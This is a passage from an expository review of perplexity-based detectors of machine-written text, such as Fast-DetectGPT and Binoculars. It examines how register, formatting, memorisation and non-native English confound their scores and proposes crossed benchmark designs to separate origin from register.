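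When one model plays both roles, −*μ̃* is the model's *entropy* over the passage, the total surprisal expected if the model itself had chosen each word. The numerator is then the log-probability plus the entropy. Bao and colleagues report that, across five models in the white-box setting, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.87 and entropy alone 0.50, no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them and divides by the standard deviation, had an AUROC of 0.99. Entropy helps in combination because it measures how much choice the context leaves open, which a detector needs to judge whether a given surprisal is high or low.

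Under this formula, text sampled from the scoring model's own probabilities would score zero on average, because its words would be as probable as expected. Bao and colleagues found that human passages scored close to zero and machine passages around 3. The machine passages must therefore have used probable words more often than such sampling would. So Fast-DetectGPT responds to how strongly a text favours probable words within its context, whereas raw perplexity also depends on how predictable the context makes the next word.

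### Binoculars: a ratio in place of a difference

Hans and colleagues designed their detector, Binoculars, to correct for the missing prompt. It uses nearly the same ingredients as Fast-DetectGPT but divides one by the other:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\sum_{t}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the passage's log-perplexity, and the denominator is its *log cross-perplexity*, which measures how unlikely one model's predicted tokens are, on average, under another model's predictions for the same passage. Both should be divided by the number of tokens, but that factor cancels. In the default version, *p* is Falcon-7B-Instruct and *q* is Falcon-7B, the same model before instruction tuning. The detector labels a passage machine-written if the ratio is below about 0.901. Human text averages around 1, and strings of random tokens averaged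 about 1.35.

The lease and the chatbot's explanation of a landlord's duties show why this helps. Suppose both have an average surprisal of 1.6. In the lease, the preceding words leave few reasonable continuations, so the expected surprisal is 1.5. In the chatbot's explanation, the expected surprisal is 2.0 because the text could have continued in many ways, but the chatbot kept picking likely ones. In the table, both passages are 100 tokens long and the standard deviation is 1.5 per token, or 15 for the whole passage. All the figures are invented.

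| | Lease | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected surprisal | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | (150 − 160) / 15 = −0.7 | (200 − 160) / 15 = 2.7 |
| Binoculars | 1.6 / 1.5 = 1.07 | 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.80 |

Binoculars classifies the lease as human and the answer as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT's scores are also close to the averages Bao and colleagues found for human and machine text. The correction worked as well on the passage about a capybara in an observatory, which scored 0.73 because the ratio allows for text that is surprising throughout.

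Asking for an unusual style also had little effect on Binoculars' accuracy. Hans and colleagues had LLaMA-2-13B-chat write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, without robotic-sounding words, or as a pirate. The pirate voice raised the miss rate the most, but only by 1%. In their main result, published in 2024, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text in news, creative writing and student essays while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts.

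### What the correction leaves in place

The ratio adjusts for how much choice a context offers, but not for a human writer who always takes the conventional option. Suppose a model gives the stock word a probability of 0.9 at each of ten points in a lease and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among ten alternatives. The stock word has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and each alternative 6.64 bits. With the same model in both roles, the expected surprisal is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 6.64, or about 0.80 bits.

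A solicitor who departs from the stock word in one of the ten places has an average surprisal of 0.80 bits and a ratio of 1. One who always uses the stock word averages 0.15 bits and has a ratio of 0.19, far below the threshold. The lease in the earlier table scored 1.07 only because its drafter departed from the formulas slightly more than the probabilities implied. Writers in some registers follow formulas more strictly than in others, so register can still affect the score after the correction.

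Memorised text is an extreme case. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine side of the threshold, and the US Constitution scored lowest, at 0.76. Measuring how often detectors mistake more ordinary human writing in predictable registers for machine text requires error rates for each type of text.

The correction also depends on the quality of the models that calculate it. If *p* and *q* model a register poorly, they will also misjudge how surprising its text should be. Binoculars often classified machine text as human when it was in Urdu or another language scarce in the training data, and Hans and colleagues suspect that the Falcon models' weakness in those languages was the cause. Bao and colleagues accept that no single model covers every language and domain.

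### Shuffling the text

La Cava and Tagarelli's detector, Luminol-AIDetect, compares a passage with a scrambled version of itself. They reason that a model ties each sentence closely to the one before, so shuffling should damage machine text more than human text. The program shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence. It then measures the perplexity of both versions with GPT-Neo and combines the two figures in several ways, including their sum, difference and ratio. For each combination, it checks whether the value is more typical of human or machine texts in that domain, and it labels the passage by majority vote.

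Dividing the shuffled perplexity by the original cancels the general difficulty of the vocabulary and topic, which are the same in both versions. La Cava and Tagarelli account for register by fitting separate human and machine distributions for each domain in advance, so the user has to tell the program the domain. Averaged over the domains in RAID, their detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.5% and missed 1.7%. La Cava and Tagarelli tuned the settings separately to reduce false positives and to reduce misses, so the two figures for their detector may come from different configurations.

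Paragraph count may also be a confounder in their data. RAID stores each human text as a single paragraph, while the machine texts usually have several. The table gives the median perplexity of the original and shuffled versions.

| Domain | Paragraphs per machine text | Machine: original, shuffled | Human: original, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 18.6 | 6.8, 116.8 | 26.1, 29.5 |
| Recipes | 15.2 | 2.3, 10.3 | 6.4, 8.7 |
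| News | 9.7 | 4.3, 43.5 | 12.7, 16.3 |
| Books | 4.2 | 5.2, 7.1 | 18.3, 21.5 |
| Abstracts | 2.4 | 4.5, 6.0 | 10.9, 14.8 |

Shuffling raises perplexity sharply in the domains where machine texts have many short paragraphs. It scrambles the words of a one-sentence paragraph, which ruins the grammar, but only reorders the sentences of a human text written as one long paragraph. The detector may therefore be partly measuring line breaks.

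GPT-3's scientific abstracts averaged 1.08 paragraphs, nearly matching the human layout, so they help test whether the method detects more than layout. A rank test found no significant difference between these abstracts and the human ones in the ratio of shuffled to original perplexity (p = 0.71). Scoring with GPT-2 instead of GPT-Neo produced a moderate difference, so the method may detect some signal beyond layout. Giving the human and machine texts the same paragraph breaks would show how much.

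### Results on newer models

The headline figures from 2023 and 2024 come mostly from text by GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and similar models, all now several generations old. Some of the figures started to fall almost immediately. Bao and colleagues tested the methods on news, stories and biomedical answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, using GPT-Neo as the scoring model. The table gives the average AUROCs.

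| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 |

DetectGPT easily beat the simple average on open models in the white-box setting but did worse than it on both chatbots. Fast-DetectGPT held up better, although its inventors ran that comparison themselves.

Later tests rank the corrected methods differently. In *Mixture of Detectors* (2025), Fast-DetectGPT classified 96.4% of texts correctly with a Falcon model as scorer and 85.8% with GPT-Neo, while Binoculars managed 72.2%. All three accuracies fell below 37% on texts altered to evade detection. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a three-way classification test, Binoculars scored higher than Fast-DetectGPT on text from each of four models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max).

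In *Mixture of Detectors*, Fast-DetectGPT's two scores differed only because the scoring model changed, so some of the disagreement between tests may have the same cause. Researchers have responded by updating the scorers. *SPADE* (2026), published in November, runs both methods with pairs of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models as well as Falcon. It also includes a new method, NTS, which scores a text at a high and a low *temperature* (a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities) and uses the difference as its signal.

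Detection scores depend on the mixture of texts in a test as well as the age of the models. Basani and Chen ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on MAGE, a benchmark whose generators include older families such as OPT and BLOOM. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.76, respectively, on stories alone, with many models as generators, and 0.71 and 0.70 on a mixture of domains. Stories may simply be easier to classify, as Mitchell and colleagues found for nearly every method they tried.

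The discrepancy is larger on RAID. Basani and Chen pooled its eight domains and report that Binoculars caught 79% of machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate. La Cava and Tagarelli scored each domain separately, averaged the results, and found that it caught about 98% at a 0.5% false-positive rate. The two teams' samples and settings may differ in other ways, but pooling should lower the detection rate if the ratio corrects only partly for register, because one threshold then has to work for recipes, poems and abstracts.

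## Whether human writing in predictable registers is mistaken for machine text

Much of the worry that detectors mistake predictable human writing for machine text goes back to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays machine-written. All seven flagged 18 of them, and at least one flagged 89. On 88 essays by American eighth-graders, the average false-positive rate was about 5%.

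The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which fits the idea that they were flagged for being predictable. The comparison with the eighth-graders is weaker evidence because, besides presumably being native speakers, they were probably younger and had answered different questions.

### Rewriting the essays

To test whether word choice caused the false positives, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT edit the TOEFL essays to make the vocabulary more like a native speaker's. The average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, perplexity rose, and all seven detectors still flagged only one essay. They also had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's. Perplexity fell, and the share flagged rose from about 5% to about 57%.

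Enriching the TOEFL essays is the more informative test. The writers and topics stayed the same, so neither can explain why the detectors flagged fewer essays afterwards. The edit also added machine-chosen words, so detectors that responded to origin should have flagged more. Simplifying the American essays is harder to interpret, because some of the increase in flagged essays could come from detectors correctly picking up ChatGPT's editing. But ChatGPT edited both sets, and the detectors flagged 57% of the simplified American essays and 11.6% of the enriched TOEFL essays, so machine editing alone can't explain the difference.

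The experiment doesn't show which property of the wording mattered, because the seven detectors included trained classifiers and a richer vocabulary changes more than perplexity. Proficiency is also different from register. TOEFL candidates all write in the same situation, and these writers probably stood out because they had smaller vocabularies. Still, a property of human writing other than authorship changed the scores a lot, and register could do the same.

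Perplexity also varied among professionals writing in one genre. Liang and colleagues measured the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after they controlled for review scores. With so many papers, that p-value suggests a small difference, and an author's country is only a rough guide to their first language.

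Editing by a chatbot can make human writing look more like machine text. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, polishing scholarly abstracts with either of two chatbots raised the scores from all three detectors. GPTZero gave the abstracts a mean AI probability of 19.8% after editing by ChatGPT o1 and 55.5% after editing by Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental. Editing had the opposite effect for Liang and colleagues, who asked for richer vocabulary in essays that used a limited range of words. Scholarly abstracts already have a rich vocabulary, so a chatbot's edits may mostly replace the author's phrasing with its own.

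The 61.3% figure comes from 2023 detectors, most of which used GPT-2. Commercial classifiers now have reported false-positive rates near zero, but the experiment is still useful evidence of what can change a detector's score.

### Detectors built for a single exam

Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE (an exam for graduate-school applicants), reached a very different result. They trained detectors on GRE essays, using linguistic features and perplexity, and the detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy. According to Schnell, the team found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native speakers.

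Both results can be right, because the same feature can be fair or unfair depending on the human texts used to set the threshold. Suppose ChatGPT's essays have a perplexity of around 20, non-native speakers' essays 35 and native speakers' essays 60 (invented figures), and a detector flags anything below its threshold. A developer who has collected only native speakers' essays might set the threshold at 40, which separates those essays perfectly from ChatGPT's but flags most non-native speakers' essays. A developer with both kinds of human essay would set it at about 27 and flag few of either. Schnell argues more generally that a validation result applies to a detector only under the conditions of the test. His examples include a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild in an exam, who don't write from one common distribution of human prose.

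Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, also from ETS, explains that detection is easier in exams because the questions and time limits are fixed and the organisers have many genuine answers. Hao trained detectors on essays answering two public GRE questions, using only GPT-2's perplexity for the whole essay and its distribution across sentences. The detectors performed very well when the AI essays in training and testing came from the same model, and the models tested ranged up to GPT-5. So perplexity can still be a strong signal when the register is constant. Hao describes accurate detection in open settings as an unresolved problem.

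Resetting the cut-off on local human writing also keeps false positives low in Kazakh, a language that detector developers have mostly ignored. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) set the thresholds of several detectors that need no training so that they would flag 1% of a sample of human-written Kazakh. These detectors flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human texts, but they missed much of the machine text. One publicly available trained detector, used as downloaded, flagged 81.4% of human passages and tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text.

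### Proficiency, first language and field of study

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, tested ten detectors on essays by 2,569 people, mostly Asian learners of English but including 73 native speakers. Each person wrote one essay about banning smoking in restaurants and one about part-time jobs. Twelve language models wrote counterparts to every essay, imitating writers of different genders, fields of study and levels of English. Li and Wan set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate and used regression to separate the effects of these characteristics.

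Proficiency had a statistically significant effect on accuracy for all ten detectors. Language environment (whether people used English as a native, second or foreign language) had a significant effect for nine detectors, field of study for five, and gender for none.

Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and DetectGPT were all less accurate for native speakers than for learners, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues' experiment might suggest. Binoculars classified 89.8% of texts correctly for native speakers and 94% to 95% at each learner level. The differences were smaller for the other two detectors.

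These figures neither confirm nor refute a bias against learners, because they combine human and machine essays, with twelve machine essays for every human one. A detector that labeled every essay in a group as machine-written would be wrong about every human writer but still right 92% of the time. Lower accuracy for native speakers could mean only that machine essays imitating native speakers are harder to detect.

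The results by field of study also don't show whether detectors have trouble with academic registers, because students in every field wrote about the same two topics. A chemist's opinion on smoking in restaurants, for example, isn't scientific prose. DetectGPT was most accurate for humanities students (79.4%) and least accurate for life scientists (75.5%), while a classifier trained on GPT-2's output did better on science and technology students than on humanities students.

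Basani and Chen tested three detectors for bias against English learners on 1,426 English essays by native speakers of German and Spanish. Binoculars classified 68.3% correctly, Fast-DetectGPT 71.7% and their own detector, DivEye, 82.1%. Accuracy rose steadily with proficiency for all three, which agrees with Liang and colleagues. The detectors were 17 to 23 percentage points more accurate on contract provisions. This evidence suggests that a limited command of English lowers accuracy more than the formality of a contract does.

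### False-positive rates by register

Few tests report a separate false-positive rate for each kind of text. La Cava and Tagarelli did so for the eight domains in the RAID benchmark, averaging over 11 text generators. The table gives the percentage of human texts that three perplexity-based scores wrongly flagged as machine-generated.

| Domain | Average log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
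|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 11.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Scientific abstracts | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reddit posts | 6.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Recipes | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Reviews | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| News | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Books | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare a text's surprisal with its expected surprisal, which removes most of the false positives and reduces the gaps between domains. Binoculars flagged no human-written recipes, news articles or Wikipedia texts, but it flagged about one human-written review in 50.

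The error rates of the average log-probability detector don't track how predictable each register is. Human poems in RAID have a much higher median perplexity than human recipes, yet the detector wrongly flagged nearly three times as large a share of the poems. This is probably because each domain had its own cut-off. La Cava and Tagarelli trained a logistic regression classifier on the log-probabilities, and its false-positive and miss rates were close together in every domain (11.9% and 10.8% for poetry, 4.4% and 3.0% for recipes). A single cut-off would be very unlikely to produce that, since the average human recipe and the average machine-written poem are equally predictable.

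When each domain has its own cut-off, a register's overall predictability no longer matters, and errors depend on how much its human and machine texts overlap in predictability. Poems vary a great deal, and human ones with refrains or stock rhymes may be as predictable as a model's. A user who pastes in a text of unknown kind has to rely on a single cut-off, so average log-probability would probably do worse for that user than it does in the table.

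### Formal writing and predictable writing

Scientific abstracts are a good test of whether formality makes human text look machine-written. The human abstracts in RAID scored between 20 and 25 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, a range that usually takes a graduate education to read. Average log-probability flagged 6.3% of them, its second-worst result, but Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged only 0.8%. La Cava and Tagarelli's own detector, which compares a text with a shuffled copy, flagged 0.2%. It more often made the opposite error, missing 15.3% of the machine-written abstracts, mostly from a single family of models made by Cohere.

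Formal vocabulary can even make a text less predictable, because technical words are rare and so have high surprisal. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write abstracts for 145 student projects, and the most successful detector caught 68% of them. When they asked ChatGPT to rewrite the abstracts in "advanced technical language", perplexity rose and no detector caught more than 28%.

Set phrases such as "jointly and severally liable" make a text more predictable, even when their words are uncommon. How predictable a formal text is therefore depends on how much of its formality comes from vocabulary and how much from set phrases. Informal text can be formulaic too. Recipes, for example, had the lowest median perplexity of the kinds of human text in RAID for which the previous section gave figures.

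Whether a detector mistakes predictable human writing for machine text also depends on what it measures. A contract's surprisal may be low on average but still vary sharply from word to word. DivEye measures that variation, and Basani and Chen found that, of three kinds of human writing, it classified contract provisions as human with the highest confidence. They attribute this to sharp peaks in surprisal, which they consider typical of human writing. DivEye's scores for learners' essays largely overlapped with those for a general mixture of texts.

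DivEye's success may instead come from its training data, which included three quarters of the contract corpus, all of it written by humans. Unless the machine-written half of the training data also consisted of contracts, DivEye could have learned to treat contract language as a sign of human authorship, and register would then have inflated its accuracy. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which don't learn from labelled examples, still classified over 90% of the legal texts correctly. That is better evidence that contracts needn't be a problem for scores that correct for context, though we can't tell from accuracy alone how many of the errors were human contracts.

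People also suspect machine authorship when a person's prose seems formal or rigid. Several autistic writers have described false accusations, and one student thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2025) tested 59,947 Reddit posts with a classifier that OpenAI trained to recognise GPT-2's output. Some posts came from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar style of post. The classifier flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the shares were 1.7% and 1.2%, and the odds of a post being flagged were about 50% higher for the autism forums after adjusting for other features.

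The detector was more likely to flag posts with low perplexity, but perplexity can't explain the gap between the groups, because posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity on average. The detector must have responded to something else, perhaps a feature of autistic people's writing or just the topics discussed on those forums. The gap is also small, about one extra flagged post in 200, and Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from where people posted.

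### Texts that a model has memorised

Detectors flag the US Constitution and the Declaration of Independence mainly because language models have memorised them, and only partly because they are formal.

Hans and colleagues point out that a memorised text was written by a person but is also likely to be produced by a language model. They think labelling such texts as machine-written may be acceptable or even desirable for catching plagiarism, but undesirable for removing model-written text from a training corpus.

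Researchers use nearly the same measurement to test whether a text was in a model's training data, a task called *membership inference*. The basic evidence is unusually low surprisal. Some tests also compare the text with slightly reworded copies, much as DetectGPT does. If the original is much more probable than the copies, researchers infer that the model trained on it. DetectGPT would classify the text as machine-written based on the same result, so that result alone is not enough to safely draw either conclusion.

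Scoring a text with a model trained only on earlier writing can help separate memorisation from register. A lease that a solicitor drafted in 2015 should still be predictable to a model trained on text from before that year, because the model would have learned from other leases. A famous speech from 2015 should be much less predictable to that model than to a later one, because the earlier model could not have memorised it.

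Stock clauses make it hard to separate the effects of register and memorisation. A lease may be unique as a whole, but its clause on governing law may appear word for word in thousands of others. The earlier model could predict that clause partly because it had memorised the exact words and partly because leases usually contain something similar. A detector that flags the lease may therefore be responding to both register and memorisation.

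## How to test whether a score follows origin or register

A high AUROC shows that a detector ranked the machine texts in a test set above the human ones. Whether it did so because of their origin depends on how else the two halves of the set differ. Suppose a language model gives human forum posts an average log-perplexity of 3.6, human legal text 2.2 and machine-written legal text 2.0 (invented figures, in natural logarithms). A benchmark that sets the forum posts against the machine legal text will find a gap of 1.6:

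$$3.6 - 2.0 = (3.6 - 2.2) + (2.2 - 2.0) = 1.4 + 0.2$$

The human and machine legal texts share a register, so only the 0.2 difference between them comes from origin. The remaining 1.4 is a difference between two kinds of human writing.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The detector's AUROC on this benchmark would be 0.998. A threshold of 2.8, halfway between the groups, would catch 98% of the machine texts and flag 2% of the human posts. On legal text alone, the AUROC would be 0.64, and the same threshold would flag 93% of the human documents.

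Gaps measured on real texts are nearly as large as the invented one. *Detecting the Machine* reports perplexity ratios of 0.24 to 0.45, or differences of 0.8 to 1.4 in log-perplexity. The ratios come from HC3 and ELI5, two collections of questions with human and model answers. Human and model answers to the same question share a topic but can differ in register, so part of the gap may come from register too.

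### How origin comes to coincide with other properties

Benchmark developers usually collect the human texts in a test set and generate the machine texts separately. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes the resulting differences. Human texts come from existing platforms and machine texts from a model's programming interface, so the source predicts the label. The genres of the human texts depend on what the platforms host, and those of the machine texts on what the developer requested. Human texts also keep the formatting of the platform that published them.

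Formatting alone can reveal which texts are machine-written. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten sets of scientific texts from six public benchmarks. In the sets of arXiv abstracts, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, with a median line of 76 characters, while the models had returned each abstract as one block, with median lines of about 480. In the arXiv part of SemEval-2024, a public competition for detectors, every human abstract contained a double space but only 2% of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space classifies 99% of that set correctly.

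They also fitted a simple classifier to 27 surface features, such as sentence length and comma rate, none of which depends on which words a text contains. On the SemEval arXiv abstracts, it had a macro-F1 of 0.997 (a score that averages performance on the human and machine classes, where 1 is perfect), while the best of three real detectors scored 0.786. Text length alone came close to chance on several of the ten sets, and its AUROC reached about 0.78 on only two.

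Line breaks reflect how a text was stored, not its register, but register is again a possible explanation in the benchmarks with clean formatting. In GPABench2 and CHEAT, which both consist of abstracts, the four formatting features did little better than chance. Vocabulary still separated the classes almost perfectly, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace to a difference in average word length. They regard this as a real difference in style and therefore a legitimate signal. Word length is also one of the features on Biber's first dimension, so a linguist could just as well call this a difference in register between human and machine abstracts.

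Topic can also coincide with origin, and trained detectors learn this link. Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, call such links, which hold in the training data but fail elsewhere, *spurious correlations*. They trained a detector based on BERT, a widely used language model, on student essays about car-free cities and distance learning. They then searched its intermediate layers for neurons that responded strongly to topic words in both the human and the machine essays, reasoning that such neurons follow topic rather than origin.

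Setting as few as 20 of these neurons to zero, about 0.05% of the total, raised accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points on unfamiliar essays, news and question answers. Zeroing random neurons had little effect. Accuracy on the hardest collection was still 66% afterward, so topic was only part of the problem.

The same repair, removing neurons that follow topic, made a detector worse when topic and origin were entangled in the training essays. Borile and Abrate used a statistical topic model to group essays by vocabulary, and some groups were almost entirely human-written or almost entirely machine-written. A detector trained on those groups lost up to 5.2 points when they removed its "topic" neurons, while one trained on balanced groups gained up to 1.4. In the detector trained on unbalanced groups, the topic neurons also carried information about origin, so removing them damaged detection.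 Borile and Abrate's method finds confounders through keywords, and they acknowledge that it may miss abstract or stylistic ones, which would include much of register. That is a reason to separate topic, register and origin when building the data, before training a detector on it.

### The crossed design

The benchmark in the worked example lacks one kind of text, machine-written forum posts. If those score 3.0 (also invented), the four averages are:

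| | Forum posts | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Machine | 3.0 | 2.0 |

In a *crossed design*, every register contains both human and machine texts, written to the same tasks. A researcher would choose the registers in which people will use the detector and write tasks for each, such as replying to a thread about a broken boiler or drafting a clause about repairs. People and several different models would then do every task. Each combination of register and origin needs texts from more than one platform or model, or the source will predict the label. All the texts should pass through the same software, so that line breaks, headings and length don't depend on who or what wrote them.

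The four averages can then be split into parts:

$$s_{or} = \mu + \alpha_o + \beta_r + \gamma_{or}$$

Here *s* is the average score for origin *o* in register *r*, *μ* is the average of all the cells, *α* is the effect of origin, *β* is the effect of register and *γ* is their *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of origin in a given register differs from *α*. In the example, *μ* is 2.7. Human origin adds 0.2 and machine origin subtracts 0.2, forum posts add 0.6 and legal text subtracts 0.6, and the interaction adds or subtracts 0.1. Human forum posts therefore score 2.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 3.6.

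So the average gap between origins is 0.4 and the average gap between registers is 1.2. The opening calculation gave 0.2 and 1.4 because it went from human forum posts to machine legal text by way of human legal text. Going by way of machine forum posts gives 0.6 for origin and 1.0 for register. Both routes are correct, but a benchmark with a missing cell can't show that they differ. The crossed design averages the two routes and measures their difference as interaction.

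Interaction matters to anyone who has to use the detector. The example's gap between human and machine text is 0.6 in forum posts and 0.2 in legal text, so no choice of threshold will make the detector work well on contracts. With the same standard deviation of 0.4, the possible test sets give very different results:

| Human texts | Machine texts | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Legal text | 1.6 | 0.998 |
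| Forum posts | Forum posts | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| Legal text | Legal text | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Legal text | Forum posts | −0.8 | 0.08 |

In the bottom row, the detector nearly always ranks a solicitor's document as more machine-like than a chatbot's forum post. All four rows use the same scores from the same detector.

RAID is close to a crossed design because it has human and machine texts in each of its eight domains. La Cava and Tagarelli tested average log-probability on one domain at a time. Averaged over the domains, it wrongly flagged 4.8% of human texts and missed 5.0% of machine texts. Within a single domain, predictability therefore separates human from machine text much better than in the invented example.

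These error rates don't show how far scores shift between domains, which is the register effect that a crossed analysis would measure. None of the eight domains is legal text, such as contracts.

### What it means to match register

A researcher who builds a crossed design must decide what "the same register" means. One option is to give people and models the same task. If a model then answers a casual forum question in the style of an encyclopaedia, that difference counts as an effect of origin. The other option is to measure the finished texts, for example with Biber's dimensions, and compare only those with similar scores. A model's encyclopaedic forum post would then be excluded or compared with human encyclopaedia articles.

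Matching texts by task suits a teacher who wants to know whether a detector can tell a student's essay from a chatbot's answer to the same assignment. With this method, though, differences that disappear when a user asks for a more casual style may be mistaken for signs of origin. Matching by measured features is stricter, but if models do have a characteristic register, it removes part of the evidence that they wrote the text. Reporting both results would show how much of a detector's success depends on register differences between people and models doing the same task.

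Human-written text is the hardest part of a crossed test to collect. Text from before ChatGPT is certain to be human, but a scoring model may have memorised it. Newer text has to be written under supervision. The Czech experiment, in which 200 people each wrote four letters in a day, shows that this is feasible. Having a model do the same four tasks would have been enough to make it a crossed test of detectors.

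Even a good crossed test goes out of date, because both human and machine writing change. Schnell points out that people adapt to AI tools and edit machine passages, which another model may then edit again.

Far more researchers have varied how machine text is generated than have varied writing conditions while keeping origin fixed. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth built a benchmark spanning six prompting methods, seven models and four domains to explain why detectors fail on unfamiliar text. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers and found none that measured the effect of writing conditions separately, though he searched mostly in English and later found two relevant Russian studies he had missed.

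### Baselines that ought to fail

Most existing benchmarks aren't crossed, but a researcher can still check how badly they are confounded. The method is to train classifiers on information that has nothing to do with how a model writes, and see how well they do:

- A *source-only* baseline receives the name of the platform or model that supplied the text.
- A *genre-only* baseline receives the genre label.
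- A *format-only* baseline receives counts of things like line breaks, headings and bold type.
- A *length-only* baseline receives the length of the text.

On a clean test set, each of these baselines should have an AUROC near 0.5. If the format-only baseline reaches 0.98, a detector that also reaches 0.98 may have learned only formatting.

A strong baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a detector may have learned something else. Testing whether it relies on the shortcut requires changing the shortcut without changing the words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this by re-wrapping machine-written abstracts so that their line breaks looked human. As a placebo, they reformatted the same abstracts in the typical machine layout. The human layout lowered the machine score from the detector released with HC3 by 0.20 to 0.27 more than the placebo did. The scores from RADAR, a detector trained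 against a program that paraphrases text to evade it, hardly changed.

One collection in their study had the reverse pattern, with line breaks in some of the machine texts and none in the human ones. In that collection, the machine layout flipped 41.8% of the HC3 detector's correct verdicts to "human", compared with 7.9% for the human layout. The detector treated line breaks as a sign of a human writer whichever texts they came from, so an unlucky choice of texts probably doesn't explain the result.

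A detector that relies on a formatting clue can fail on data without it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on arXiv sets. It scored 0.995 or better on held-out texts from the same set, but 0.333 on four benchmarks without the clue, which is the score for giving every text the same label. Removing the formatting differences before training raised the score on those benchmarks to 0.652. DeBERTa could not use the clue because its tokenizer discards line breaks, and it scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv sets. Comparing the two models on the arXiv sets alone would therefore have favored RoBERTa, which relied on line breaks.

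Among the ten sets, however, those with the strongest surface clues were not the ones whose detectors did worst on new text. Ten sets are too few to settle the matter, but a detector can evidently fail there for reasons these baselines don't measure.

### One origin, three briefs, four scores

Kirichenko's own experiment, on Russian text, holds origin fixed and changes the instructions. Of the 1,882 documents in his corpus, 1,079 are machine-written and 803 are human-written. He gave 45 writing tasks to four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra), and each model did every task twice under each of three briefs. One brief was neutral, one set strict editorial rules, and one included instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. The tasks covered analytical articles, commercial copy and SEO articles, which companies publish to rank well in search engines.

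He scored the documents in four ways. A style index adds up countable features, with weights he fixed before collecting the data. A classifier learns its own weights for 22 such features. The third score is average surprisal under an open Russian language model, the same measure that simple perplexity-based detectors use. Finally, a chat model rates each text against a rubric. The table gives the average change from the neutral brief, comparing texts by the same model on the same task.

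| Score | Brief to avoid machine features | Strict editorial brief |
|---|---|---|
| Style index (0 to 100) | −1.77, less machine-like | +3.28, more machine-like |
| Classifier (probability) | −0.094, less machine-like | +0.052, more machine-like |
| Average surprisal | +0.114, less machine-like | +0.013, no clear change |
| Judge model (0 to 100) | +0.52, more machine-like | +0.51, inconclusive |

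When Kirichenko told models to avoid machine-like writing, three scores moved toward "human" and the judge's score moved the other way. He takes this as a sign that detectors have no single quality of machine-likeness to measure. The judge's score is weak evidence for that, because the judge gave 86% of all documents one of two values and repeated runs on the same text agreed only moderately. A shift of half a point on its 100-point scale may therefore mean little.

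The style index shows this more clearly, because its total divides exactly into formatting and everything else. The formatting part fell by 3.44 points under the brief to avoid machine features, while the rest rose by 1.67. The models apparently used less formatting, such as headings and bold type, but their prose became slightly more machine-like as the index measures it. Whether the brief worked therefore depends on whether formatting counts. The classifier's shift also disappeared when Kirichenko retrained the classifier without formatting features.

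The brief had a modest effect on average surprisal. A rise of 0.114 is an increase of about 12% in perplexity, and the strict brief changed perplexity by about 1%. All three briefs asked for the same article in the same genre, so they changed the writing situation far less than a move from a contract to a forum post would.

### When the source gives away the answer

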